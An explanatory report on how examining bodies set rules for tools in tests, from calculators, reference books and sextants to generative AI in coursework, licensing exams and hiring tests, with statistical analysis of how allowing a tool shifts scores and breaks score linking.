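Many of ABIM's doctors now take the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, an open-book test they complete outside a test centre. ABIM's president, Furman McDonald, explained how AI fits into the test at a meeting in May 2026. According to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026), doctors may use anything they would consult in practice except another person, but they may not copy whole questions and answer choices anywhere, including into an AI tool. McDonald added that ABIM may start to test responsible use of AI if it becomes essential to medical practice.

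ABIM enforces the ban on copying by looking for statistical signs that doctors have shared questions or seen them in advance, and by monitoring online forums and AI tools for leaked material. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (McDonald, 2026) reports that ABIM had suspended a small number of the nearly 90,000 participants and cancelled the assessments of a few others, who must now take a proctored examination.

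The rule keeps questions secret, but it does little to separate what the doctor knows from what the AI knows. A doctor breaks the rule by pasting a question about a patient with kidney failure into an AI model, but apparently not by asking the same model in her own words which drug is safest in kidney failure, and she may get the same answer. The 2017 trial offers little reassurance, because a doctor using UpToDate had to find the right article and apply it to the case, and a current AI model can do both.

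### Engineers give up their own books

American engineers who want a licence take the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) examination. When it was given on paper, it was open book, and candidates could bring as many references as they liked. *The PE Exam* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2018) describes candidates arriving with rolling suitcases, crates on hand trucks and, at one site, a rolling bookcase. A long-serving volunteer examiner noticed that well-prepared candidates tended to bring only a small armload.

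The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the examination, began moving it to computers in January 2018. Candidates now get a searchable electronic handbook beside the questions and may not bring books. Civil engineers last sat the examination with their own books in October 2021, according to the exam-preparation company PPI. NCEES had worried about what candidates brought into the room, but it worried more that they could copy questions into the margins of their textbooks and take them out. The new test centres also had no space for large numbers of books, and NCEES wanted candidates in different states, such as Maine and New Mexico, to sit the examination under the same conditions.

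Some of the volunteers who write the examination resisted. The chemical engineers "fought tooth and nail", one of them recalled, before agreeing. They then spent 18 months compiling a 597-page handbook, and found errors and inconsistencies in the references that engineers had been using. A candidate could previously have lost marks because her textbook was unreliable.

Candidates still have hundreds of pages of equations and tables, so PPI's description of the new format as closed book is misleading. NCEES publishes this handbook free, and candidates can study it beforehand. They no longer have to build a personal library and learn where to find things in it, but they also can't rely on a textbook's explanations or worked examples. NCEES's director of examination services told Kaplan-Leiserson that the handbook supplies the equations, but candidates have to know how to apply them. The examination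 therefore tests understanding more strictly than it did under the old rule, though it is less like working in an engineer's office.

### Lawyers and the rules of evidence

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the tests that most American states use to license lawyers. It planned to introduce a new version, the NextGen bar exam, in July 2026. According to The National Jurist's *NextGen Bar Exam*, candidates receive statutes, case extracts or procedural rules for certain subjects, much as they would at work. For the core subjects, they are expected to know the law.

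NCBE considered giving candidates more reference material. During pilot testing, it randomly divided about 1,400 participants, mostly final-year law students and recent graduates, into two groups and gave one a link to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what evidence US federal courts may consider. NCBE's *NextGen Research Brief* reports that the group with the rules earned 61% of the available points and the group without them 62%. Of those who had the rules, 72% consulted them, mostly to check an answer they had already reached. Access also slowed participants down, and some found it awkward to move between the rules and the questions. NCBE decided not to supply the rules.

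The pilot had no effective time limit and nothing was at stake, so participants may have searched less carefully than candidates would in a real examination. It also involved only one set of rules. ABIM and NCBE each ran a randomised trial and found that reference material slowed people down without greatly changing what the test measured or how well people did. ABIM concluded that it could safely allow the material, while NCBE concluded that it could safely leave it out. The trials could show how access would affect the examination, but each body still had to decide how much it valued realism compared with speed and simplicity.

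NCBE also supplies the rules of professional conduct when a question involves them, because lawyers already take a separate examination on those rules and NCBE did not want to test the same knowledge twice. Candidates will receive the legal materials they need for family law questions through February 2028. From July 2028, NCBE will test family law in the same way as the other core subjects, so candidates will have to know the law themselves.

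### A skill the US Navy brought back

In the cases so far, examiners mostly assumed that candidates would always have the tool. The US Navy assumed the same about satellite navigation and later had doubts. For centuries, navigators had found their position at sea by using a sextant to measure the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy, which trains officers, stopped its courses in this method, called celestial navigation, in 1998 (Laursen, 2015, *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*). The Navy ended all its training in the subject in 2006. It restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and later planned to extend it to enlisted sailors (Yachting, *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*). The academy resumed teaching it in the summer of 2015.

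Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) gives the growing threat of cyberattack as the main reason for the decision. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the academy's navigation department said that the Navy had given up celestial navigation "because computers are great", and that the problem was "there's no backup". According to an article on the U.S. Navy website, cyberattack was not the most likely cause of GPS loss, since electrical faults, ageing systems or a satellite malfunction could also leave a ship without GPS.

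In all of these cases, the system stops working and the crew know it. An electronic system can also give a wrong position while appearing to work. Michigan Public (2016) mentions a Navy ship that, according to investigators, ran aground partly because of problems with its electronic navigation. Celestial navigation can help here as well, because a sextant gives a position that does not depend on satellites, but only if someone compares the two positions while the electronic system still seems to be working.

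The academy's return to celestial navigation was also much smaller than the headlines suggested. Students received three hours on the subject within a wider navigation course, and the magazine Ocean Navigator pointed out that the syllabus left out the core work of a celestial navigator. Three hours may be enough to explain why a ship carries a sextant, but it seems very unlikely to prepare an officer to fix a ship's position in mid-ocean without electronics. The academy's offshore sailing team got closer to real practice, using GPS for the first 50 miles of a race to Bermuda and then navigating by the stars.

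### Licences that name the tool

An examiner who can't decide whether to allow a tool can allow it and record its use on the credential. Driving licences in many countries work this way. Someone who takes the test in a car with automatic transmission gets a licence for automatic cars only. Andrew West, an accounting lecturer writing in Times Higher Education, uses this example to distinguish aids that leave the tested skill intact from aids that take over part of it. The licence records the use of an automatic gearbox because the gearbox changes gear for the driver. It doesn't mention anti-lock brakes, which help every driver but still leave them to do everything the examiner wants to see.

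With a licence limited to automatics, people who will only ever drive automatics do not have to learn to use a clutch, and nobody who reads the licence will assume that they can. The limit supports validity because the licence certifies only the skill that was tested. A bookkeeping qualification could be limited in the same way, by naming the accounting package the candidate qualified with.

Restricting a driving licence to automatic cars works because a car either has manual gears or does not, a police officer can see which, and "automatic" means much the same from year to year. A certificate marked "with AI assistance" would have none of these advantages. The holder might have passed with a weak model and then work with a far stronger one, or the reverse, and an employer could not tell from the certificate which parts of the work the person had done.

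A limited licence also does not show what its holder could do without the tool, because it records only what happened on the day of the test. Some people with automatic licences can drive a manual car perfectly well but never took the test in one. An unrestricted licence can overstate current skill for the same reason. A driver who passed in a manual car and has driven automatics for the twenty years since is still entitled to drive a manual, however rusty she has become.

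A test result is almost worthless as a record of a person's skill if a tool did the whole job. West thinks no one would grant a full driving licence to a person who took the test in a self-driving car. He regards generative AI as closer to the self-driving car than to an automatic gearbox, and proposes that students should not use it in an assessment to the extent that it can perform the skill being assessed. This rule is sound for measuring unaided skill. But as AI takes on more tasks, the rule would exclude it from nearly every assessment except those that test how well people work with AI, and those may be the ones that matter for a profession that uses AI all day.

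### What moved the rules

Examining bodies most readily cite everyday use at work as their reason, and this explains the direction of some changes, since doctors were already using UpToDate and actuaries were already using Excel. It explains the timing less well. Armstrong had suggested computer-based examinations about ten years before the CAS held one, and for most of that time the society could not find a company able to run an examination in Excel with written answers. Nor does it explain why engineers, who use their own books at work, lost them in the examination, or why candidates cannot look up the rules of evidence, as any practising lawyer can.

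NCEES changed the engineers' rule because it could not control what went in and out of the exam room. Enforceability also helps to explain ABIM's position on AI. ABIM permits private AI queries, which it has almost no chance of detecting when doctors make them at home, whereas it has some chance of detecting copied questions.

Examiners who are concerned about equal access tend to end up supplying the tool themselves, as NCEES did with its handbook. They then also control what the tool can do, and that control made calculators manageable in schools. In 2018 the CAS supplied the software but left candidates to find a computer that could run it, which led to much of the trouble on exam day.

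The CAS, ABIM and NCEES hardly mentioned the reliability of aids at work or the consequences of failure when they explained these changes, but both were decisive for the Navy. This may be because some people can wait longer than others when an aid fails. A doctor who loses access to UpToDate can usually ring a colleague, and an actuary can finish the spreadsheet tomorrow, but a navigator whose ship is near rocks has to act immediately. People who supervise fast-acting AI systems may be in the navigator's position more often than the actuary's, and the examinations described here were not designed with that in mind.

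Two changes fit none of these explanations well. Calculators' annuity functions were no more reliable in 1992 than in 1988, and if the CAS dropped its ban to allow the same calculator as the SOA, the reason was administrative. The change in family law has nothing to do with tools. By July 2028, NCBE will expect new lawyers to know family law without looking it up, although they will be able to look up a custody statute as easily then as in February.

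## Rules on AI in coursework, examinations and hiring tests

Long before AI, students got help with written work from other people. A parent might suggest a better argument, a tutor might comment on a draft, and a hired proofreader might correct the grammar or rewrite whole paragraphs. *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?* (Harwood, 2018) points out that many universities had no guidelines on proofreading and that others had vague or inconsistent ones.

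Harwood gave the same master's essay to 14 people who proofread for students in the UK. A Chinese student had written it and barely passed. In about 1,800 words, one proofreader made 113 changes and comments, and another made 472, roughly one for every four words. Only one of the 14 had formal training in proofreading.

The proofreaders also disagreed about what their job was. The heaviest editor, whom Harwood calls Jackie, rewrote grammatical phrases because she would have put them differently. Helena only underlined a sentence she could not understand, because she thought it unethical to do the student's work for her. Ana told the student that she had described other people's research without supporting or criticising the argument she was discussing. Judging an argument in this way is part of the skill a master's essay is meant to test. Some proofreaders made the essay worse. Andy, for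 example, removed a correct distinction the student had drawn between two kinds of feedback.

Harwood compared the edits but did not measure how much a heavy edit would raise a mark. But a marker who sees only the finished essay cannot tell whether Jackie or Helena worked on it. Access to help was also uneven. Harwood quotes a lecturer who could ask a partner, "an accomplished scholar", to read drafts, and who thought international students paid proofreaders because they had nobody like that to ask.

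Generative AI offers all of this help and can also write the essay, at any hour and often for free. *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report by the UK's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of undergraduates used AI for assessed work, up from 53% in 2024. The figure depends on which students researchers ask. In another survey of more than 6,500 UK students, 30% did not use generative AI at all.

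### What institutions have tried

In examinations, examiners can enforce a ban on AI by watching candidates while they work. Denmark had a general ban on generative AI in upper-secondary examinations when its education ministry, Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet (2025), reviewed how schools were assessing pupils. A ban on AI at home restrains only the students who choose to obey it and puts them at a disadvantage, so banning AI in coursework means moving the work into a supervised room or dropping it. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI and integrity of exams* (2026) reports that the Caribbean Examinations Council is phasing out school-based assessment by 2028 and that France has cut back the assignments that pupils take home.

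Many universities instead say, task by task, what students may use AI for. Under a "traffic light" system, a lecturer might label an essay orange, meaning that AI may edit it but not write it. It makes sense to allow help with skills that are not being assessed, such as spelling in a history essay. Phillip Dawson, lead author on *Validity matters more than cheating*, accepts that reasoning. Times Higher Education's *AI* (2025) reports that he told a conference he cannot do referencing by hand and does not care. But he called it a "fantasy land" to expect instructions alone to limit AI use, because without supervision nobody can be sure how students used it. An orange label may still help honest students see what a task should teach them, but it gives the marker no evidence about how they wrote the essay.

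Dawson wants universities to change the assessments themselves. The University of Sydney (2024) has done this with its "two-lane approach", scheduled for the second semester of 2025. Students do secure assessments in person under supervision, to show what each can do. In open assessments, they may use any tool. Lecturers can ban, limit or allow AI in a secure assessment, but a table in University of Sydney slides shows that they may not restrict it in an open one, where they could not enforce the restriction. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment* defends this rule on the ground that universities that rely on instructions could lose the trust of employers and the public.

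The two lanes let a lecturer assess skill with AI as well as skill without it. But if a degree average combines secure tests with open projects, an employer can't tell from it what the graduate can do without AI. A split calculator test has the same problem when examiners add the two marks together. *Navigating AI in Higher Education* describes the University of Sydney's remedy, in which faculties draw up an assessment plan for each degree, with secure tasks that confirm what the student has learned. An employer can then rely on the degree as a whole, though still not on the average.

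Denmark still lets upper-secondary students write major papers at home, but they must now orally defend any exam paper they write there. Orie reports in *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments* that the ministry announced this emergency rule on 6 August 2026. It covers about 9,000 students on a two-year course called the Higher Preparatory Examination. The ministry also told schools to monitor screens and filter internet access during examinations, and encouraged them to have students do more of their writing in school.

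A student who cannot explain her own paper probably did not write it, or did not understand it. A good defence is weaker evidence that she wrote it, because a student who spends a week studying a paper that AI wrote may also defend it well. Her defence shows that she understands the subject, but not that she could have researched and written the paper. Oral defences also take a lot of examiners' time. At 20 minutes each, 9,000 of them would take one examiner 3,000 hours.

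The Danish teachers' association wants students to prepare for oral examinations without AI, but the education ministry planned a trial for 2026 that would allow it. The Daily Tribune's *Denmark to Let Students Use AI in English Oral Exams Starting 2026* reports that students taking oral English could use any tool, including AI, during an hour's preparation before presenting in person, while students taking written English had to do part of the paper by hand. The ministry's education agency, STUK (2025), was looking for formats in which AI would help students learn and cheating would be harder.

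Schools and universities can also ask students to disclose their use of AI. Danske Gymnasier (2025), which represents Danish upper-secondary schools, proposed a trial in which students would declare AI use in a major project and then reflect on it in the oral examination. In the UK, QAA found that declarations had become almost routine at universities that had responded to AI. A declaration gives the marker an account of the help the writer had, which Harwood's essay lacked. But students who broke the rules have a strong reason to leave it blank, and even some students in QAA's focus groups who had followed the rules were reluctant to declare their AI use because they feared how the marker would react.

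### What detection can establish

Universities would need fewer of these measures if they could tell from a text whether AI had written it. In a 2024 University of Reading study that QAA cites, researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers in five undergraduate modules. The answers went undetected 94% of the time and scored, on average, half a grade higher than real students' work. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, considers it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty, according to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore advises institutions to focus on redesigning assessments instead of investing mainly in detection.

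Detection software also flags honest work. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those but flags 2% of the others. It would flag 40 essays written by AI and 19 written by students, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. QAA reports particular concern about false accusations against neurodivergent students and those who speak English as a second language. Some students in its focus groups knew people who added mistakes on purpose to make their work look human.

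Even a perfect detector would show only that AI had produced some of the words. If the task was orange, the university would still have to find out whether the student had asked AI to edit the essay or to write it, and the results may look the same.

### England reconsiders coursework

In 2026, Ofqual advised exam boards on how to protect coursework, and by the end of the year it was preparing to change some coursework. Its advice note of 27 April, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), added no new requirements but explained which assessments are most at risk. Students can use AI more easily on an essay written over several weeks at home than in a live performance or a short supervised task. A question about a particular set of data may be harder for AI to answer, although Ofqual warned that specific tasks can encourage other kinds of cheating. High stakes give students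 a reason to cheat, but very low stakes are also a risk because students may think that AI use hardly matters.

Ofqual also asked boards to consider what their precautions might damage. If a board cuts off internet access, students may be unable to show the full range of their research skills. If moderators, who check the marking of coursework, concentrate on looking for AI, they have less time for everything else. Boards may use detection software as evidence, but should not decide a case on that evidence alone. When the skill being tested includes using AI, boards should set clear limits on that use and keep AI out of the parts of the assessment where it does not belong. If no precaution is good enough, they may have to remove or replace the assessment.

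In a speech planned for July, Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in England's reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). On 18 November he wrote to the exam boards again, saying it was increasingly difficult to tell reliably whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, was entirely the student's own (Ofqual, 2026, *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*). Ofqual will soon propose changes to the coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English qualifications, which students take at about 18, and may go on to other subjects.

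Bauckham did not say what would replace the coursework, and he accepted that some kinds are not especially vulnerable. A timed examination can show whether a student can argue a case in an hour or two, but hardly whether she can plan an inquiry, follow it for several weeks and revise a long essay. If Ofqual moves all the marks to examinations, it will know better who did the work but will have less evidence of those longer-term skills. Supervised writing sessions spread over several weeks would preserve more of that evidence but take more of teachers' time.

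In the other half of the letter, Bauckham worried about wearable devices in the examination hall, which are becoming more sophisticated and now include AI. He expects boards to train invigilators and other staff in time for summer 2027, but he told them not to rely on invigilators alone, and asked for their plans before the end of November. By 30 November the boards were hurrying to arrange the training, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026). An examination hall is still far easier to secure than a student's bedroom. But if Ofqual cuts coursework, more of each grade will depend on examinations, and a student who cheats with a concealed device will gain more from it.

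### Why many universities resist a general return to exams

Some universities are also moving towards supervised work. Dyson says the law school at University College London is using more in-person assessment. Staff who took part in QAA's discussions in spring 2026 doubted that their institutions could do this for everyone. They worried about finding rooms for large groups and staff time for oral examinations, and about students for whom speaking tests are a barrier. Asking for drafts as well as the final essay gives staff more to mark, and some students felt that the university was checking for cheating instead of looking at what they had learned.

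In *Beyond integrity and security*, Ambrose, a course director at Ireland's Digital Learning Institute, argues that passing an examination does not prove a student can use a skill in practice. Ambrose gives the example of a nursing student who passes a test of drug calculations in a quiet hall but may not be able to do them safely on a ward at three in the morning during a cardiac arrest. Ambrose thinks that a university should certify a skill only after it has seen the student use it in several unfamiliar situations, and that the evidence may include work done with AI.

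This is a good argument against relying on one examination, but a much weaker one against supervision. If a university collects five pieces of unsupervised work on five unfamiliar problems, the same AI model may have solved all five. The examiner has to know what help the student had in at least some of the situations.

University rules on AI are often hard for students to apply. In the 2026 survey that QAA cites, 81% of students said their university had a clear policy on AI in assessed work, up from 63% in 2024. Yet students in QAA's focus groups were still unsure what they could do. One module might allow what another on the same degree treated as misconduct, and a lecturer might disapprove of something the rules permitted. QAA also examined 173 reports from its reviews of institutions since 2023, and inconsistent practice was the most common concern. Two-lane models appeared more often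 as plans than as established practice.

QAA's focus groups included only 26 students, all of them volunteers and 19 of them in representative positions. However, the review reports make its finding about inconsistency more convincing. Inconsistent rules confuse students and make marks hard to compare, because two people on the same degree may have earned the same grade with quite different permitted help.

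QAA found that the staff it spoke to did not want formal regulation and preferred training and shared examples. This is unsurprising, since they would be subject to the regulation. Without formal regulation, each institution has to set its own rules.

### Hiring tests

Employers can change their tests more quickly than universities, and mainly need to know who will do the job well. But they still have to decide which skills candidates should show without AI. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was asking people not to use AI assistants in their job applications, although it encouraged employees to use them at work. Anthropic wanted to learn why candidates were interested in the company and how well they communicated unaided.

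By July Anthropic had relaxed the ban. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write their own first draft and then refine it with Claude. They may use AI to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home tests unless the company says so. These rules have the same weakness as a university's traffic-light system, because Anthropic cannot check who wrote the first draft.

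The AI company Elicit redesigned its engineering interviews around AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* explains that engineers increasingly need to be able to review AI-written code, and that a candidate who can't do so stands out. Some candidates had also used AI live to answer Elicit's screening questions. Elicit has not found a stable test. Soon after it wrote a new take-home problem, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which more or less solved the problem on the first attempt.

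Anthropic had the same trouble with its own models. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes designing a take-home test in late 2023 for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip, and they could use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team, including some strong engineers straight from university.

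By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the test from that point, and cut the time to two hours. This version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in two hours. The person who set that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

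Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He did not want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because the company's engineers work with AI. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But candidates typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, by which time Claude would be far ahead, and Hume feared that their best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

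He first tried a harder problem based on his own work, but Claude solved that too. He thought this was probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He then turned to puzzles with a tiny set of instructions, unlike anything an engineer would normally use. Opus 4.5 did badly on them, and candidates' early scores matched the quality of their previous work, though that comparison was informal. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.5.

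Hume was sorry to give up a realistic test. The engineers' work had moved towards difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that those systems were correct. He found these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. The puzzles are quick to score, but an employer needs separate evidence that a person who solves them can also do the engineers' work.

His account shows how improvements in the tool change what assisted performance measures. At first, candidates using AI got a wide range of scores, and the differences reflected their own skill. Once the model by itself could match the best of these candidates, a weak candidate could get a top score by delegating everything. Adding a harder problem restored the differences for a while, but each new version of the test measured a somewhat different skill.

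### How far the calculator comparison goes

As with calculators, examiners can ask whether AI replaces the skill being tested. Sydney's secure and open tasks resemble non-calculator and calculator papers, and an examiner can supply every candidate with the same approved AI model, just as the digital SAT supplies a calculator. A university could do this in a supervised room to measure how well students use AI.

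The comparison with calculators fails first because AI can do much more of the task. A student with a calculator still has to do most of a physics test. A current AI model can supply a history essay's argument, prose and references, which may leave nothing that only the student can do. Requiring an explanation protected some mathematics questions from calculators, but it does not protect an unsupervised task from AI, which can also write the explanation.

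AI also changes much faster than the calculators in Everill's history. Hume had to rewrite his test after two model releases in about six months, and a university that approves its rules once a year cannot keep up with that. One participant told QAA that their institution had been seen as a trailblazer for its early AI policy and now felt left behind.

Finally, AI use is much harder to detect than calculator use was. Pupils in the 1970s had calculators at home too, but most of their marks came from examinations, where an invigilator could see a calculator on a desk. Nobody watches a student write coursework, and a marker can seldom tell from the finished essay what helped her. Wearable devices are starting to make AI use harder to detect in the examination hall too.

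AI in coursework is more like Harwood's proofreaders than like a calculator. Like a proofreader, it can supply the skill being tested, can vary widely in quality, and leaves little trace that a marker can see. Universities tolerated the resulting uncertainty when heavy editing cost money and many students did without it. Now that almost any student can get such help, universities can no longer assume that a typical essay shows what its author can do alone.

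## What a change of rules does to scores

After an examining body allows a new tool, universities still compare this year's applicants with last year's, and ministers still ask whether pupils are improving. Part of any difference in scores between the years may come from the tool. To measure that part, researchers need matched items, which are identical questions that comparable groups answer with and without the tool.

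The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American pupils, gave nine-year-olds ten matched items in whole-number arithmetic in 1982, 1990 and 1999. It let a random subsample of pupils use calculators for these items. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, a conference paper by Loveless (2004), compared the results. In 1999, pupils with calculators got 85.3% right, and pupils without them got 57.2%. Having a calculator raised the score from 42.5% to 87.9% in multiplication, but only from 78.4% to 87.0% in addition. Nobody knows how many pupils used the calculators, so the figures show the effect of having one available.

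Calculators also changed the trend. Between 1990 and 1999 the average score rose by 2.4 percentage points with calculators and fell by 1.9 without them, and the same split appeared in all four operations. Whether arithmetic looked good and improving or poor and getting worse therefore depended on whether pupils had calculators. Loveless thinks the calculator scores probably rose because pupils had become better at using calculators as schools used them more.

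The trends are much less certain than the difference in level. The fall without calculators was not statistically significant at the 5% level on any of the ten questions, and the rise with calculators was significant on only two. In the 1980s scores had risen under both rules, by 7.0 points without calculators and 2.1 with them. According to the Fordham Institute, NAEP staff had objected to an earlier study by Loveless because it left out questions on percentages, on which pupils had done better. That objection does not affect the matched items, since he used all ten sums that nine-year-olds answered under both rules.

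### Why one correction is not enough

Addition had less room to improve than multiplication, so the two rises are hard to compare in percentage points. Testing bodies handle this with item response theory, a family of models that relate the chance of a right answer to the person and the question. The simplest is

logit P = θ − b

where P is the chance that the person answers correctly, θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. One logit of extra ability raises it to 73%, and two logits raise it to 88%.

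In this model, a tool that makes a question easier lowers b. For multiplication, the odds of a right answer were 0.425 ÷ 0.575, or 0.74, without a calculator and 0.879 ÷ 0.121, or 7.26, with one. The logarithms of these odds are −0.30 and 1.98, so the calculator lowered the difficulty by about 2.3 logits. The table applies the same calculation to each operation, using Loveless's figures for 1999.

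| Operation | Right without calculator | Right with calculator available | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.4% | 87.0% | 0.6 |
| Division | 48.3% | 77.1% | 1.3 |
| Subtraction | 59.7% | 89.2% | 1.7 |
| Multiplication | 42.5% | 87.9% | 2.3 |

No single number will convert paper scores into calculator scores, because the right correction depends on the test's mix of operations. For example, adding the average shift, about 1.5 logits, to every operation predicts 94% for addition, where pupils got 87%, and 76% for multiplication, where they got 88%.

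The calculator also changed the order of difficulty. Multiplication was the hardest operation on paper, but with calculators it was slightly easier than addition, so the calculator raised scores more on multiplication than on addition.

These shifts are approximate, partly because the model describes one person answering one question, while the percentages are averages over a national sample and two or three questions. When pupils differ in ability, averaging makes the shifts look smaller than they are for each pupil. But it shrinks them all by a similar proportion, so it cannot explain why one shift is nearly four times as large as another. A bigger weakness is that the model assumes the calculator helps every pupil by the same number of logits, which is unlikely when only some nine-year-olds know their times tables.

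The rule also affected comparisons between groups. From 1990 to 1999, the gap in subtraction scores between white and black nine-year-olds grew from 12.3 to 18.0 percentage points on paper but shrank from 13.1 to 6.3 with calculators. White pupils with calculators already scored about 90%, so they had little room to improve. The logit scale allows for this and shows the same pattern, with the gap growing from 0.5 to 0.7 logits on paper and shrinking from 1.0 to 0.6 with calculators. The samples of black pupils were fairly small, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

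### Why some tests hardly change

Researchers found much smaller effects when they tried calculators in harder mathematics tests. For *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement*, Morgan and Stevens (1991) gave trial calculus examinations to nearly 7,000 students at more than 400 high schools. About half the students could use calculators on a 40-question section, and calculators substantially improved performance on only three questions.

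The answers of students without calculators were more reliable, meaning that their results on different questions agreed better with each other. Differences between the students' own calculators may have contributed. Students whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives did better than students with ordinary scientific calculators, even on the section that needed no calculator. This suggests that stronger students tended to own better calculators, so the calculators may not explain the whole advantage.

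Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 70 SAT mathematics questions to college-bound students in their second-last year at 275 high schools. A randomly chosen half could use calculators. The effect varied by question, and some questions were harder with a calculator. The researchers also found that a calculator could make a question a better or worse measure of mathematical reasoning.

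Allowing calculators can make a question a worse or better measure of reasoning, depending on what it tests. Suppose a question asks for (37 × 48) ÷ (48 × 74). A student who notices that the 48s cancel and that 74 is twice 37 can write down ½ without calculating. With a calculator, a student who notices neither gets the same answer, so a correct answer no longer shows who had the insight. On a question that depends on setting up an equation, a calculator can prevent careless slips that have nothing to do with reasoning.

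The earlier physics example helps explain why the effects differ so much in size. If *s* is again a pupil's chance of setting up a question correctly and *c* her chance of doing the arithmetic correctly, a calculator adds *s* × (1 − *c*) to her score. If the calculator removed every arithmetic error, *s* was about 0.88 and *c* about 0.48 on NAEP's multiplication questions, which gives the observed gain of 45 points. On the addition questions, *c* was about 0.90, so pupils had little to gain. Morgan and Stevens's 40 questions were designed to be answerable without a calculator, so *c* was close to 1 for most students. If a student has a 60% chance of setting up such a question correctly and a 95% chance of doing the arithmetic correctly, a calculator adds three points.

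A tool can also make little difference when people do not know what to do with it. Loveless found no significant difference between 13-year-olds with and without calculators on a few matched NAEP items about percentages. A pupil who does not understand what "15% of 60" means will not know which numbers to multiply on the calculator.

Researchers disagree about who gains most when calculators are allowed. According to *The Use of Calculators on the ASVAB* (2018), an Office of People Analytics note on the US military's entrance test, published research shows that calculators can help stronger candidates and put weaker ones at a disadvantage. It cites Scheuneman, Camara and colleagues' *Calculator Access, Use, and Type in Relation to Performance on the SAT* (2002) and Attali's *Calculator Use on the GRE revised General Test Quantitative Reasoning Measure rGRE* (2014), a study of the US graduate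 admissions test. Attali found that on most questions, candidates who used the calculator were more likely to answer correctly than candidates of similar ability who did not. But candidates chose when to use it, and those who used it on a given question may have been the ones who had worked out what to calculate.

On the 1999 NAEP subtraction questions, calculators raised the scores of black pupils, the lower-scoring group, by 38.7 percentage points and those of white pupils by 27.0. In the SAT experiment, Bridgeman's team assigned calculators at random. White, black and Asian American students benefited about equally, and Latino students benefited slightly more.

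The formula allows for all of these results. If nearly everyone can see which calculation to do, a calculator most helps people who are bad at arithmetic, but if the hard part is choosing the calculation, it helps only people who can choose it. Practice also matters, since students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests had an advantage in the SAT experiment when calculators were allowed. An examiner therefore cannot assume that a tool will affect scores on one test as much as it did on another.

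### Linking old scores to new ones

Large testing programmes have to compare different papers even when their rules stay the same. They write new questions for each sitting so that candidates cannot learn the answers in advance, and two papers are almost never equally hard. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, points out that without such comparisons, some candidates would have an advantage just because they took an easier paper.

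A common solution is to put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both papers. If this year's candidates do better on the anchor items than last year's, the examiner concludes that they are more able. If they do equally well on the anchor items but worse on the rest of the paper, the examiner concludes the rest is harder than last year's and raises their scores to compensate.

The method assumes that an anchor item is equally hard both times, but a new tool can make this false. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) compared 1,900 high-school students who had calculators with 1,860 who did not. Calculators made some questions easier, so the anchor worked only if both groups took it under the same rule. In a larger comparison of about 92,000 students, Dorans and Lawrence also identified questions that no longer belonged in a test with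 calculators, because the calculator changed the skill those questions measured.

In this invented example, an examiner mistakes the effect of allowing calculators for a rise in ability. In the first year, candidates work without calculators and get 60% of the anchor items right. The examiner sets their average at 500, on a scale where one logit is worth 100 points. In the second year, the examiner allows calculators, and candidates get 74% of the same items right. The logit of 60% is 0.41 and the logit of 74% is 1.05, so the examiner concludes that ability has risen by 0.64 logits and reports an average of 564.

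A bridge study would have prevented the mistake. In a bridge study, the examiner tests comparable groups under the old and new conditions at the same time, so any difference between their scores comes from the conditions or from chance. Suppose the examiner picks 1,000 of the second-year candidates at random and has them work without calculators. They get 57% of the anchor items right, which puts them at 488 on the scale. Candidates' unaided skill has fallen by 12 points since the first year. Calculators raise scores by 76 points, from 488 to 564, which hid the fall.

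The examiner can now subtract 76 points from the calculator scores and continue the old scale. The reliability of this correction depends partly on the size of the bridge sample. If candidates' individual scores on the anchor items have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error is about 3 points on the scale for 1,000 people and about 8 points for 100. With only 100 people, the examiner could not be confident that skill had fallen at all.

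The correction also applies only to similar questions and the same tool. If next year's test contains more multiplication, a 76-point correction may be too small. An examiner who allowed AI would need a new bridge study for each new model, or would have to supply the same model every year.

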